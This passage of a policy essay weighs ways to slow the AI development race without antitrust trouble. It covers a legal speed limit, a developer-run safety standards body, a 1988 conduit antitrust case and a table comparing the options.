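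A law that limited the speed of development would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. Amodei has moved in this direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Gan's results support the emphasis on limiting speed. The White House accord provides for audits, which could make models safer, but in Gan's model the accord wouldn't slow the race, because each developer would gain as much as before from going faster.

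Officials could enforce a legal limit only if they could measure progress inside a company, and Anthropic's redactions show how hard that could be. The limit would also apply only where it was passed, unless other countries adopted it. Still, elected legislators would set the pace instead of the companies that profit from it, which answers much of Karpf's objection.

### A standards body run by three developers

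The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, citing people familiar with the plan, that the three companies intend to set up an AI safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

In the United States, a 2004 law limits the damages a standards body can owe if it follows fair and open procedures and notifies the authorities. But the law doesn't protect the companies that take part, so the three developers could still face claims for triple damages.

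A 1988 Supreme Court case shows how companies can use a safety standard to keep out a competing product. A private association wrote an electrical safety code that many American governments adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, paid for some 230 people to join the association and vote against allowing cheaper plastic conduit. They won by four votes. They said plastic was dangerous in a fire, and some of them may have believed it, but the court held that they could be liable under antitrust law.

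The three developers could write a standard that only the largest companies can afford to meet. If cloud companies and insurers then refused to deal with companies that did not comply, the voluntary standard would become a barrier to entry. Google could have a role in both steps, since it helps to write the standard and runs one of the largest clouds.

The body could reduce this danger by giving small developers, independent researchers and customers real votes, publishing its reasons and offering cheaper tests for less capable models. It could also help outsiders compare developers, which is difficult when each company designs its own tests. But it would have little effect on the race unless its standards made members wait for test results, and enforcing that delay more firmly would increase its legal risk.

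### How the options compare

Several options would help with one problem and make the other worse. The last column marks those conflicts.

| Option | Does it weaken the pressure to race? | Does it make developers easier to check? | Do the answers conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking mergers | Often not, since it keeps more rivals in the race | Somewhat, by keeping responsibility in one company | **Yes** |
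| Safety conditions on mergers | Hardly | Yes, if records and staff remain available | No |
| Separating cloud and model businesses | No, and a poorer laboratory may hurry | Yes, through separate accounts and a separate board | **Yes** |
| Splitting one laboratory into rivals | No, it creates a close race | Unclear, with simpler companies but more of them | Partly |
| Utility-style regulation | Somewhat, if it limits the winner's profits | Yes, if the regulator stays independent | No |
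| A single allied project | Yes among its members, but perhaps not with China | Easier for a few officials, harder for everyone else | **Yes** |
| Sharing safety tests and warnings | Hardly | Somewhat, if they also publish them | No |
| A private agreement to pause | Yes, while it holds | Only if independent evaluators can publish what they find | **Yes**, if the companies keep the terms secret |
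| A speed limit set by law | Yes, for every developer it covers | Yes, because officials must inspect to enforce it | No |
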